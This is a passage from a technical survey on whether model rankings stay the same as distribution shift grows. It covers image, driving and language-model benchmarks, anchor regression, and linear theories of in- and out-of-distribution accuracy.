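They tested more than 40 classifiers and ranked them by how much accuracy they lost. Under the cartoon shift, the models they compared kept the same order at every strength, although the gaps between them widened. Under the painting shift, a standard vision transformer lost the least at low strength but fell behind the others at high strength. Rankings also changed under some other shifts and under the contrast corruption from ImageNet-C.

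The vision transformer led early because it lost little accuracy at first, but it also started with lower accuracy. Its mean corruption error over the whole benchmark was higher than that of four other architectures of comparable size, at 0.569 compared with 0.359 to 0.498, on a scale where AlexNet scores 1.

Small differences in accuracy can arise by chance, so Dünkel and colleagues count two models as tied if their one-sigma intervals overlap. For a model with accuracy $p$ on $n$ images, the usual formula for one sigma is

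$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Each combination of shift and strength has about 2,290 images on average, so at 80% accuracy $\sigma$ is about 0.84 points, and two models have to differ by about 1.7 points to get different ranks. This rule is fairly lenient, because two equally good models tested on separate images would get different ranks about 16% of the time. Here the models are tested on the same images and probably make many of the same mistakes, so false differences should be rarer than that.

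Reversals also appear in plain accuracy, averaged over all 14 shifts:

| Classifier | Strength 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2, huge | 94% | 93% | 91% | 89% | 84% |
| DINOv2, large | 92% | 92% | 91% | 89% | 86% |
| ConvNeXt, base | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (336 pixels) | 88% | 88% | 87% | 86% | 83% |
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% |

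ConvNeXt base, a modern convolutional network, is four points more accurate than this version of CLIP at strength 1 and four points less accurate at strength 2.5. For 37 of the classifiers, the published averages give a rank correlation of about 0.62 between these two strengths. The accuracies are rounded to whole percentages, so many models tie, especially at strength 1. No model has lost more than about two points at that strength, so the models rank much as they do on unshifted images.

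Without the six versions of CLIP, the correlation rises to about 0.72. The filter that removed unrecognisable images may also have favoured CLIP. It used CLIP and DINOv2, another pretrained network, so images that these two could no longer match to their class were more likely to be removed. Dünkel and colleagues kept ImageNet-trained networks out of the filter to avoid biasing the test, but they also tested classifiers from the CLIP and DINOv2 families, which hold up unusually well at high strength. Some of the reversals could therefore come from the filter.

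### The first strength at which a model fails

With a continuous shift, one can ask when a classifier first gets a particular image wrong. Dünkel and colleagues call this strength the image's failure point. For a classifier $f$, and an image $X(s)$ of class $c$ at strength $s$, it is

$$s_{\text{fail}} = \min\{\,s : f(X(s)) \neq c\,\}.$$

The share of failure points at or below $s$ can differ from the error rate at $s$, because a model that first fails on an image at one strength may classify it correctly at a higher one. The failure points are only as precise as the strengths tested, which are half a unit apart.

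Failures build up gradually under snow, but many of those under the cartoon shift appear at strength 1.5, possibly because the models start to answer "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. Models also differ under the same shift. In the painting style, ConvNeXt's failures rise sharply at strength 1.5, while those of DeiT3, a vision transformer with a newer training recipe, increase gradually. Testing both models only up to strength 1 would miss this difference.

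Accuracy under mild shift was even less useful for predicting accuracy under strong shift with a ResNet-50 that Dünkel and colleagues trained on ten kinds of real objects. Under generated weather, the model's accuracy stayed around 95% up to strength 1.5 and began to fall at 2, with the largest drop in fog.

### Driving data: the most accurate model or the most stable one?

The difference between keeping accuracy and being accurate matters a great deal in Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*. They tested models that predict where road users will go next, as a self-driving car has to do. They took about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and split them in three ways, each time training on one kind of scene and testing on another:

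- scenes with unusually many irrelevant road users, which the researchers then removed from the test scenes
- scenes with unusually high safety relevance, for example because several paths cross the car's own
- scenes with unusual road layouts, here mostly long, straight roads

Each shift has one held-out set and no graded strengths.

Navarro and colleagues score each model in two ways. Both scores divide a reference error by the model's own error, so higher is better. *Quality* takes the reference from a naive predictor that knows neither the map nor the other road users. *Stability* takes it from the same model trained and tested on a random split. If $q$ is this ratio for one error measure, the score is the average of

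$$\sqrt{q_{\text{seen}} \times q_{\text{unseen}}}$$

over five error measures. The table gives each model's average over the three shifts. The last two columns give the final error for the road-layout shift, which is the distance between the true end position and the closest of six predictions.

| Model | Quality | Stability | Final error, seen layouts | Final error, unseen layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
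| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 | 2.72 m | 2.93 m |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 | 2.53 m | 3.46 m |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 | 3.24 m | 3.49 m |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 | 3.88 m | 4.56 m |
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 | 8.04 m | 7.68 m |

The rankings by quality and stability are nearly opposite (rank correlation −0.8). The naive predictor is the most stable and by far the least accurate.

A user choosing a predictor needs the one with the lowest absolute error in the conditions the car will meet. The quality score reflects this better than the stability score, because a large error is still dangerous even if it was just as large before the shift. But the quality score gives familiar and unfamiliar scenes equal weight and combines different kinds of error. Wayformer has the best quality score, yet under all three shifts AutoBot's predicted paths came within 0.25 metres of another road user's real path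 less often than any other model's. That measure is worth checking separately if collisions are the main concern.

Stability is more useful for spotting a lead that may not last. AutoBot's final error is 0.19 metres lower than Wayformer's on familiar road layouts. On unfamiliar layouts, AutoBot's error grows by 37% and Wayformer's by 8%, which leaves AutoBot 0.52 metres behind. This changes the top of the ranking, but the result is fragile because Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split. Wayformer was also already slightly ahead on familiar layouts when the final error included a penalty for low confidence.

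Apart from this swap, the models' order by final error was the same on seen and unseen scenes under all three shifts. Their order by collisions did not change. The near-opposite rankings therefore come from comparing two definitions of robustness, and are little evidence of whether the better model stays better.

### Language models with reworded and reformatted questions

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) ranked six open-weight language models on several benchmarks before and after altering the questions in ways that keep the right answer the same, such as adding typing errors or choosing different words. The order changed in 63% of cases. Even a single swap between neighbours counts as a change, though it leaves a rank correlation of 0.94.

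The changes that disrupted the rankings most look trivial to a person. In the zero-shot setting, where the prompt has no worked examples, adding line breaks before and after the question gave an average rank correlation of 0.63 with the original order, and adding quotation marks gave 0.67. The correlation was higher for typing errors (0.82) and extra spaces around punctuation (0.91). The order was generally more stable when the prompt included worked examples, but the correlation was still only 0.74 for both line breaks and quotation marks.

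These correlations were computed on each benchmark separately and then averaged, and much of the reshuffling disappears when the scores are pooled. When the six models are ranked by their average accuracy over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the line breaks leave the original zero-shot order unchanged. Quotation marks swap only one pair. Qwen3-8B drops from 78.5% to 62.0% and falls behind the smaller Qwen3-4B, which drops from 75.7% to 68.5%. Someone choosing a general-purpose model would therefore see fewer reversals than someone choosing a model for one of these tasks.

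*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon et al., 2026) changed the wording more thoroughly, using a language model to replace words with synonyms or rearrange sentences, for example from active to passive. It then ranked 23 models on three benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many subjects, SQuAD has questions whose answers appear in a given passage, and AMEGA tests whether free-form medical answers follow clinical guidelines.

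The 23 models form 253 pairs, so Kendall's $\tau$ is easy to convert into a number of swapped pairs. The counts assume that no models tie.

| Benchmark | $\tau$, synonyms | Pairs swapped | $\tau$, rearranged sentences | Pairs swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.98 | about 3 | 0.99 | about 1 |
| SQuAD | 0.93 | about 9 | 0.87 | about 16 |
| AMEGA | 0.89 | about 14 | 0.87 | about 16 |

The amount of accuracy lost poorly predicts how much the ranking changes. Substituting synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by 7.7 points on average but hardly changed the ranking. Rearranging sentences lowered a word-overlap score on SQuAD by only 2.7 points but changed the ranking much more.

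Some of the changes in rank happened because the models' scores were close to begin with. GPT-4.1-Nano fell from eighth to twelfth place on SQuAD when Kostić and colleagues replaced words with synonyms. But on one of the benchmark's three measures, which gives partial credit for paraphrased answers, it went from 0.1 points ahead of Gemma 3 27B to only 0.5 points behind.

The rewording may also have changed the meaning of some questions. In one MMLU item about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", which is not the name of his theory. Romanou and colleagues used a language model to check for this problem in the four types of change most likely to cause it. The model classified 99.8% of the altered questions as keeping the information needed to answer them.

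Both studies compare original questions with altered ones, so neither tests whether a ranking under slight rewording holds under heavy rewording. Romanou and colleagues varied the number of changes, but only for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, and two models are too few to say much about rankings. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as typing errors increased, but quotation marks caused sharper drops once there were many of them.

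### Language models under increasing noise

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, tested more models at several perturbation strengths. They wanted a way to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot. Their method inserts one, two or three invisible characters after every visible one, so a person sees the normal question but the model receives it as single characters separated by noise. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

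| Model | No insertions | 1 per character | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8% | 66.3% | 34.3% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 43.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |

"Thinking" means that the model works through the problem at length before answering. All six settings score within 2.3 points of each other on clean questions, and their order there barely predicts their order at three insertions (rank correlation 0.20). DeepSeek-Reasoner moves from fifth place to first. Qwen3-235B with thinking scores highest on clean questions but 34 points below the best model at the highest strength.

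The models' ranking at one insertion is a much better guide to their ranking at more insertions. It is identical to the ranking at two insertions and correlates at 0.89 with the ranking at three, where two neighbouring pairs swap. One of those pairs has accuracy close to zero. The best model at one insertion is also the best at three. On a second test, with 100 programming problems, the rankings at one and two insertions were again identical, and only the two worst models swapped at three.

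This is good evidence that the ranking of models under some shift can predict their ranking under a stronger version of the same shift, even when their ranking on clean data cannot. It is weaker evidence about mild shifts, because inserting one character for every character of text already cuts Qwen3-30B's accuracy by more than half.

Adding more noise can also improve accuracy. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted the visible letter "A" instead, Qwen3-30B solved only 3.2% of the problems with one insertion per character, but more with two. The software that splits text into units for the model had often merged a single "A" with its neighbours. When the researchers forced it to treat every character separately, accuracy fell with each added letter. The number of inserted letters is therefore a reliable measure of the shift's strength only if the text is always split into the same kind of units.

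Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, used more ordinary typing errors, replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard in 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the words. Across four open-weight models, average accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.9% at the lowest rate to 19.1% at the highest. Conversational fillers such as "um" had almost no effect, although they also made the prompts longer.

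At the 10% rate, the ranking of the four models changed little. The top two, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 2 9B, swapped places on GSM8K and on a yes-or-no reading test, where their scores had been almost equal. On two common-sense tests, the ranking stayed the same even though each model's score fell by between 7 and 19 points.

Zhu and colleagues also compared these models with commercial ones at this rate. Averaged over the four tests, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning scored 90.5% on clean questions, and the much older GPT-4o scored 87.8%. With typing errors, GPT-5.4 fell to 75.8%, below GPT-4o's 79.8%. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 lost less and stayed in first place. But reasoning helped DeepSeek and the larger Qwen3 model with invisible characters, so it does not consistently make models more or less robust to noisy text.

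GPT-5.4 is the newest commercial model in any of these comparisons, and the comparison that includes it covers only one rate of typing errors. So we still don't know how today's leading models would rank as typing errors become more frequent.

### How much the order changes, and what that costs

The table puts a few of these comparisons side by side, with Spearman's correlation and the loss from choosing the first ranking's winner.

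| Shift | First ranking | Second ranking | Models | Correlation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images, average of 14 shifts | Strength 1 | Strength 2.5 | 37 | 0.62 | 2 points |
| Invisible characters, GSM8K | 1 insertion | 3 insertions | 6 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Invisible characters, GSM8K | Clean | 3 insertions | 6 | 0.20 | 34 points |
| Typing errors, average of four tests | Clean | 10% of words | 7 | 0.96 | 0 |
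| Unfamiliar road layouts, final error | Seen | Unseen | 5 | 0.90 | 0.52 m |

Only the first two rows compare a weaker shift with a stronger one. In both, the model that did best under the weaker shift stayed at or near the top under the stronger one, though many models below it changed places in the generated images. The average over 14 shifts can hide larger losses under a single shift, such as painting.

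Model rankings often change at least slightly, but not always. The order held under the cartoon shift and nearly held on MMLU when the questions were reworded. It also held in driving scenes with high safety relevance, where every model's final error increased. The largest loss came from choosing among models that scored almost the same on clean questions but very differently under noise.

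## Why would the better model under a mild shift become the worse one under a strong shift?

A model can lead under a mild shift because it uses information that becomes misleading under a stronger one. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) gives a hospital example. Doctors give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, to severely ill patients, so patients who receive them die more often. A model can therefore predict deaths more accurately by using prescriptions. The drugs should raise blood pressure everywhere, but the link between prescriptions and deaths depends on each hospital's treatment policy. Prescriptions would still help the model in a hospital with a slightly different policy. In a hospital that gave the drugs to much healthier patients, they would make its predictions worse, and a model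 that ignored prescriptions could be more accurate there despite being less accurate under the mild shift.

Prescriptions are a fragile feature here: very informative in the training data, but only while the policy stays roughly the same.

### Three predictors and a fragile feature

Two features are enough to produce a reversal. Let $Y$ be the quantity to predict, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

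$$X_1 = Y + N_1, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2 + tD.$$

The noise terms $N_1$ and $N_2$ have variances 1 and 0.25, the disturbance $D$ has variance 1, and all three are independent with mean 0. The degree of shift is $t$. $X_1$ is a poor measurement of $Y$ that the shift does not affect. $X_2$ is a much better measurement at $t=0$, but the shift adds a disturbance of variance $t^2$ to it.

A predictor $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ misses $Y$ by

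$$(1-w_1-w_2)Y - w_1N_1 - w_2N_2 - w_2tD.$$

The terms are independent, so their variances add up to the expected squared error:

$$E(t) = (1-w_1-w_2)^2 + w_1^2 + 0.25\,w_2^2 + w_2^2t^2.$$

Only the last term depends on the shift, and it grows with the square of the weight on $X_2$.

For a known $t$, the best weight on each feature is the inverse of its noise variance divided by a total. The total is the sum of both inverses plus 1 from the variance of $Y$. At $t=0$ the inverses are 1 for $X_1$ and 4 for $X_2$, so the total is 6 and the weights are 1/6 and 4/6. At $t=1$ the noise variance of $X_2$ is 1.25, so its inverse is 0.8 and the total is 2.8. The weights are then 1/2.8 = 5/14 and 0.8/2.8 = 4/14. A third predictor doesn't use $X_2$ and gives $X_1$ a weight of 1/2.

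| Predictor | Squared error | $t=0$ | $t=0.5$ | $t=1$ | $t=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for $t=0$ | $0.167 + 0.444t^2$ | 0.167 | 0.278 | 0.611 | 1.944 |
| Tuned for $t=1$ | $0.276 + 0.082t^2$ | 0.276 | 0.296 | 0.357 | 0.602 |
| $X_1$ only | $0.5$ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The predictor tuned for $t=0$ is the best of the three up to about $t=0.55$, the one tuned for $t=1$ is best from there to about $t=1.66$, and the one that uses only $X_1$ is best beyond that. The ranking at $t=2$ is the reverse of the ranking at $t=0.5$. A developer who picked the best predictor at $t=0.5$ would have a squared error of 1.944 at $t=2$, compared with 0.5 for the predictor that uses only $X_1$ and 1 for always predicting 0.

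In the same example, an improvement can turn into a loss as the shift grows. Suppose a developer starts with a model that uses $X_1$ alone, then adds $X_2$ and uses the weights that are best at $t=0$. This lowers the error by 0.333 at $t=0$ and by 0.222 at $t=0.5$, but raises it by 0.111 at $t=1$. More training data from $t=0$ would not help, because the weights are already the best for that distribution.

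### What the slope reveals

At $t=0.5$, the predictor tuned for $t=0$ still has a slightly lower error than the one tuned for $t=1$. But between $t=0$ and $t=0.5$ its error rises by 0.111, more than five times as much as the other predictor's. This faster rise, rather than the error at $t=0.5$ itself, is the sign that the ranking could reverse under a stronger shift.

If we know that the error has the form $a + bt^2$, we can recover both curves from these two tests and calculate where they cross. Straight lines through the same points give a first crossing at 0.6, which is nearly right, but a second at 5.5 instead of 1.66. They also give an error of 0.611 at $t=2$ for the predictor tuned for $t=0$, which is less than a third of the true value.

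Small measurement errors matter even with the right formula. Extrapolating from $t=0.5$ to $t=2$ multiplies any error in the measured rise by 16, so an error of 0.01 becomes 0.16. Real curves may not follow such a formula. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with misleading hair colour, the early slope would have been falsely reassuring.

### Anchor regression

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that covers the range between the predictor that is best without any shift and the one that is safest under very strong shift. The method needs training data that already vary and a record of where the variation comes from, such as the hospital, the day or the laboratory batch. This record is called the anchor, $A$, and nothing else in the system may influence it.

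Let $R = Y - X^{\top}b$ be the error of a linear predictor with weights $b$. Write $P_AR$ for the part of the error that the anchor predicts. When the anchor is a list of hospitals, $P_AR$ is the average error in each hospital, and $R - P_AR$ is the scatter around that average. Anchor regression chooses the weights that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - P_AR)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_AR)^2\big].$$

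With $\gamma = 1$, the two parts add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is ordinary least squares. A larger $\gamma$ adds a penalty on errors that differ systematically between hospitals.

The main theorem connects this penalty to the strength of future shifts. It assumes that the features, $Y$ and any hidden variables $H$ depend on each other linearly, and that the anchor moves them by adding a term $MA$, where $M$ is a fixed matrix. A shift replaces $MA$ with some other vector $v$. Then, for every choice of weights $b$,

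$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - P_AR)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_AR)^2\big] = \sup_{v \in C^{\gamma}} \mathbb{E}_v\big[R^2\big],$$

where

$$C^{\gamma} = \{v : vv^{\top} \preceq \gamma\, M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^{\top}]\,M^{\top}\}.$$

The left side can be computed from training data alone. The right side is the worst expected squared error over all shifts in the directions that the anchor produced in training, up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times their typical size there. The original proof assumes that the noise is independent of the anchor. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) showed that the two only need to be uncorrelated, which allows some hospitals to have noisier data than others.

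The theorem holds for any weights, so it also describes how two linear models compare as shifts grow. Each model's worst-case error is a straight line in $\gamma$, with the scatter as its intercept and the penalised part as its slope. Two different lines cross at most once. If the model with the lower error at small $\gamma$ has the steeper line, it will have the higher error beyond the crossing point, which can be calculated from the training data. The slopes can predict this reversal because the error is known to be linear in this setting.

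The three predictors above are all anchor regressions. If the training data contained the disturbance at $t=1$ and the anchor recorded it, the objective would be exactly $E(\sqrt{\gamma})$. Setting $\gamma=0$ gives the predictor tuned for $t=0$, and $\gamma=1$ gives the one tuned for $t=1$. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the weight on $X_2$ goes to zero, leaving only $X_1$.

### The causal predictor

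Under stricter conditions, the predictor at the far end is the causal one, which uses only the features' effect on $Y$. These conditions require the anchor to be a valid instrument, meaning that it affects $Y$ only through the features and is unrelated to the hidden variables. The limit in the three-predictor example is not causal in this sense, because $Y$ causes $X_1$.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example where the conditions hold. The anchor $A$ is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, $H$ is a hidden variable, and

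$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y,$$

where $H$ and both noise terms have variance 1. Raising $X$ by one unit raises $Y$ by one unit, so the causal weight is 1. But a high $X$ is also a sign of a high $H$, which raises $Y$ further, so ordinary least squares gives $X$ a weight of 1.67. These equations imply the following errors when a shift sets $A$ to a fixed value $t$.

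| Predictor | Weight on $X$ | Squared error | Best of the four for $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0$ | 2 | $3 + t^2$ | up to 0.63 |
| Least squares ($\gamma = 1$) | 1.67 | $3.22 + 0.44t^2$ | 0.63 to 1.48 |
| $\gamma = 5$ | 1.29 | $4.02 + 0.08t^2$ | 1.48 to 3.46 |
| Causal ($\gamma \to \infty$) | 1 | $5$ | above 3.46 |

The causal predictor is perfectly stable, but it is a poor choice for most of this range. Its error at $t=0$ is two thirds higher than that of the predictor with $\gamma=0$. Its stability also requires the shift to act on $X$. In a second example, where the shift acts on the hidden variable, the causal predictor did worse than the other three at every strength. Whether a feature is fragile or dependable therefore depends on the kind of shift.

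The trade-off behind these reversals remains even with unlimited training data. Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020) point out in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* that this penalty is meant to protect against shifts, whereas most penalties in regression are meant to reduce errors from small samples.

### How far the anchor guarantee reaches

Guarding against a strong shift in one direction can mean also guarding against shifts in other directions that never occur. Londschien gives an example with two features. In 90% of the training data, the anchor moves the first feature by 1 in either direction, and in the other 10% it moves the second feature by 3. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both features, so covering the rare shifts, whose squared size is 9, requires a $\gamma$ of at least 10. That also protects the first feature against shifts of size 3, which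 never occur in the training data, and makes the predictor less accurate on the common data. Londschien's alternative penalises the average over only the worst-affected environments, and covers the rare shifts with $\gamma=1$.

The record of the anchor may also be inaccurate. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021) proved in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* that noise in the record shrinks the set of shifts the model is protected against. With one anchor variable and $\gamma=5$, a perfect record protects against shifts up to about 2.2 times the size seen in training. If half of the variance in the record is noise, the limit falls to about 1.7 times. Developers generally can't tell how noisy a record is from that record alone, so they may not know which limit applies. Two suitable records with independent noise restore the full guarantee.

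Shifts in directions that the anchor never produced are even harder, because the training data no longer determine the worst-case error. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) examines this problem for anchor regression and ordinary least squares.

On real data, the trade-off appears roughly as the theory predicts. Rothenhäusler and colleagues predicted hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from the weather, with the day as the anchor, and ranked the test days by error. A penalty of about 0.35 gave the lowest error at the 5th percentile, among the easiest days. At the 90th percentile, the best penalty was about 2, which reduced the error by 10% compared with least squares. They found the best penalties on the test days themselves, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated. A day with large errors also does not necessarily have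 a strong shift, though the two coincide in the idealised case where all variables are jointly Gaussian.

The evidence from intensive care is more relevant because it compares hospitals that resemble the training data with others that probably differ more. Londschien and colleagues used data on 400,000 patients from nine databases. They expected three of the databases, including one from a Chinese children's hospital, to differ most from the rest, and in most experiments used those three only for testing. The anchor penalty improved predictions most for the most dissimilar targets. We would expect this if ordinary training relies on fragile features that harm predictions more as the shift grows.

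### A model in which the order holds

Older theory on distribution shift gives little information about order. A typical result, which Miller and colleagues contrast with their own findings, bounds the change in a model's accuracy by a distance $d$ between the two distributions:

$$|\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f) - \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)| \le d.$$

If $d$ is 0.1, two models with ID accuracies of 90% and 85% could have OOD accuracies of 80% and 95%. The bound rules out a reversal only when their ID accuracies differ by more than 20 points.

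To explain why real models follow a line so closely, Miller and colleagues analysed a simple classification problem. The label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The input $x$ has $d$ features and follows a Gaussian distribution with mean $y\mu$ and the same noise variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The shift changes the mean and the noise level to

$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = c\,\sigma,$$

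where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ answers with the sign of $\theta^{\top}x$, and its ID accuracy is $\Phi(\theta^{\top}\mu / \|\theta\|\sigma)$. Putting in the shifted values gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{c\,\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^{\top}\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

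The first term is a straight line through the origin on the probit scale. The second is the deviation from it, and it is small because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the deviation is no larger than

$$\frac{\beta}{c\,\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is 0.27 with 100 features and 0.009 with 100,000. For 1,000 classifiers at once, the 0.009 rises only to 0.015. The classifiers must have no information about $\Delta$, which is true if they were trained only on data from the original distribution. Pretraining on data that resemble the shifted distribution can violate this condition, and so can an adversary who chooses $\Delta$ based on a particular classifier.

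In the equation, raising the noise level $c$ divides both terms by the same number, which brings the models' scores closer together but never changes their order. If a stronger shift only adds noise, a mild test therefore ranks these classifiers the same way as a harsh one, given enough test data. The order can change when the displacement $\beta$ grows or the surviving signal $\alpha$ shrinks, because the random term then becomes larger relative to the differences between models.

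### Noise that matches the data and noise that doesn't

The result about noise depends on the original noise being equally strong in every direction. Suppose instead that it has covariance matrix $\Sigma$, with some directions much quieter than others, and that the shift adds noise of variance $s^2$ to every feature. The shifted accuracy on the probit scale is then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\theta^{\top}\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^{\top}\Sigma\,\theta + s^2\|\theta\|^2}}.$$

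The extra term $s^2\|\theta\|^2$ penalises large weights, and classifiers need large weights to exploit a faint but clean signal.

As an invented example, suppose one feature has mean 1 and noise variance 1, and a second has mean 0.2 and noise variance 0.01. The second feature has a smaller signal but is more informative, because its mean is twice the standard deviation of its noise, while the first feature's mean is equal to the standard deviation of its noise. The best classifier at $s=0$ gives the second feature 20 times the weight of the first.

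| Added noise | Both features | First feature only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 84.1% |
| $s = 0.1$ on each feature | 95.2% | 84.0% |
| $s = 0.5$ on each feature | 68.7% | 81.4% |
| Three times the existing noise variance on each feature | 86.8% | 69.1% |

In the first three rows, the classifiers' order reverses at about $s=0.23$. In the last row, the added noise has a covariance proportional to that of the original noise. It halves both classifiers' scores on the probit scale, and no amount of it would change their order.

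Miller and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of Gaussian noise of similar magnitude. Ordinary noise, which is independent across pixels and has the same variance in each, gave the weak fit between ID and OOD accuracy mentioned earlier ($R^2$ = 0.44). Noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images raised $R^2$ to 0.93. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so fine detail makes up little of the variance, and ordinary noise obscures it first. Models that rely on fine detail to different extents would then lose different amounts of accuracy.

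This is good evidence that covariance matters, since the images and models were the same in both tests, but it doesn't show that covariance is the whole explanation. Matched noise also has smooth blotches instead of grain, and networks may respond to that for reasons unrelated to covariance. Miller and colleagues also found that many corruptions give a straighter line on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, but didn't explain why.

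In their simulations with uneven noise, classifiers trained with a stronger penalty on the sum of squared weights did best after the shift. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights did not give good OOD accuracy. So a standard training choice can determine how much a model relies on fragile features.

Wrong labels in the training data can also push models towards features that fail under shift. Sanyal and colleagues proved a lower bound on the OOD error of a linear classifier and identified conditions on label noise and irrelevant features that make this error large. Their result helps explain why higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy when they corrupted the labels of satellite images.

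### Models that make the same mistakes

In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra look only at which examples each model gets right, without assuming Gaussian data or linear classifiers. Let $p$ be the share of examples that only the better model gets right, and $q$ the share that only the weaker model gets right. The better model's lead in accuracy is then $p - q$. If $q$ is zero, the better model gets right every example that the weaker one does, and they say that it dominates the weaker model.

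Among 66 ImageNet models, $q$ was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs. It was also smaller for pairs whose accuracies differed more. The models make far more of their mistakes on the same pictures than they would if their mistakes were independent.

Mania and Sra combine this with a measure of how much a shift changes such shares. They record which of three models are right on each example, and compare how common each combination is before and after the shift. They exclude the cases where all three models are right or all three are wrong, because these move every model's accuracy equally. Each remaining combination's share on ImageNet-V2 was at least 0.69 times its ImageNet share minus 0.5 percentage points, and at most 1.38 times its ImageNet share plus 0.8 points.

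They use these limits to prove that accuracies lie near a line, but the same limits also give a condition for order. For a pair of models, each share covers two combinations, so the fixed amounts double. The better model is certain to stay ahead if

$$0.69\,p - 0.01 > 1.38\,q + 0.016.$$

The better model is guaranteed to stay ahead with a lead of 3.8 points if it dominates the weaker model, or 8.8 points if $q$ is 5%. It may also stay ahead with a smaller lead, but the condition doesn't guarantee it. A stronger shift widens the limits. If they were 0.4 and 2 and the fixed amounts stayed the same, a model with $q$ at 5% would need a lead of about 26 points for the same guarantee.

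Mania and Sra also construct a case where the models' order changes although the shift stays within the ImageNet-V2 limits. Three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% and make their mistakes independently. After the shift, their accuracies are 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, so the second model falls behind the first. The shift makes examples that only the first model classifies correctly more common and examples that only the second classifies correctly rarer. This can happen easily when the models rely on different features.

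Models that share a fragile feature tend to fail on the same examples, so their ranking can stay the same under a strong shift even as all of them become inaccurate. Comparing them under mild shift may therefore rank them reliably without exposing the weakness they share. A model that learned from different data is more likely to fail on different examples, which can change the ranking. Mania and Sra suspect that this is why CLIP does better on ImageNet-V2 than its ImageNet accuracy would suggest.

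### What the theories leave out for deep networks

In the linear theories, the features are fixed and models differ only in how they weight them. A deep network learns its own features, and these can vary between training runs, which may be why equally accurate networks performed so differently on the new hospital in Camelyon17. To apply the linear results to such networks, we would need to know which internal features each network uses and how the shift changes them. Pixel covariance is at best a rough substitute for that information.

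Deep networks also need not respond to a shift in proportion to its size. A linear predictor's squared error grows with $t^2$ because the predictor only multiplies the disturbance by a weight. A deep network can suppress a small disturbance completely and fail abruptly on a larger one. Its accuracy can also level off near chance, so two robustness curves that have crossed may meet again there, where the models' order means little.

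Two models that agree almost everywhere in the training data can differ greatly outside its range. There, a linear model continues its trend and may give extreme predictions, while a set of trees predicts a constant value. Londschien and colleagues extended anchor regression to boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees into one predictor, but they had almost no theoretical guarantee for this version. They note that nonlinear methods generally cannot extrapolate reliably to shifted data. Rothenhäusler and colleagues conjecture that a nonlinear version of anchor regression would behave much like the linear one, but the set of shifts it protects against is harder to describe.

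The anchor theorem also applies only to squared error and to shifts that add something to the variables. Blurring an image or covering part of it does more than add a constant. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (Kook, Sick and Bühlmann, 2021) extends the penalty to other outcomes, such as ordered categories, but the largest penalty then generally no longer gives the causal model.

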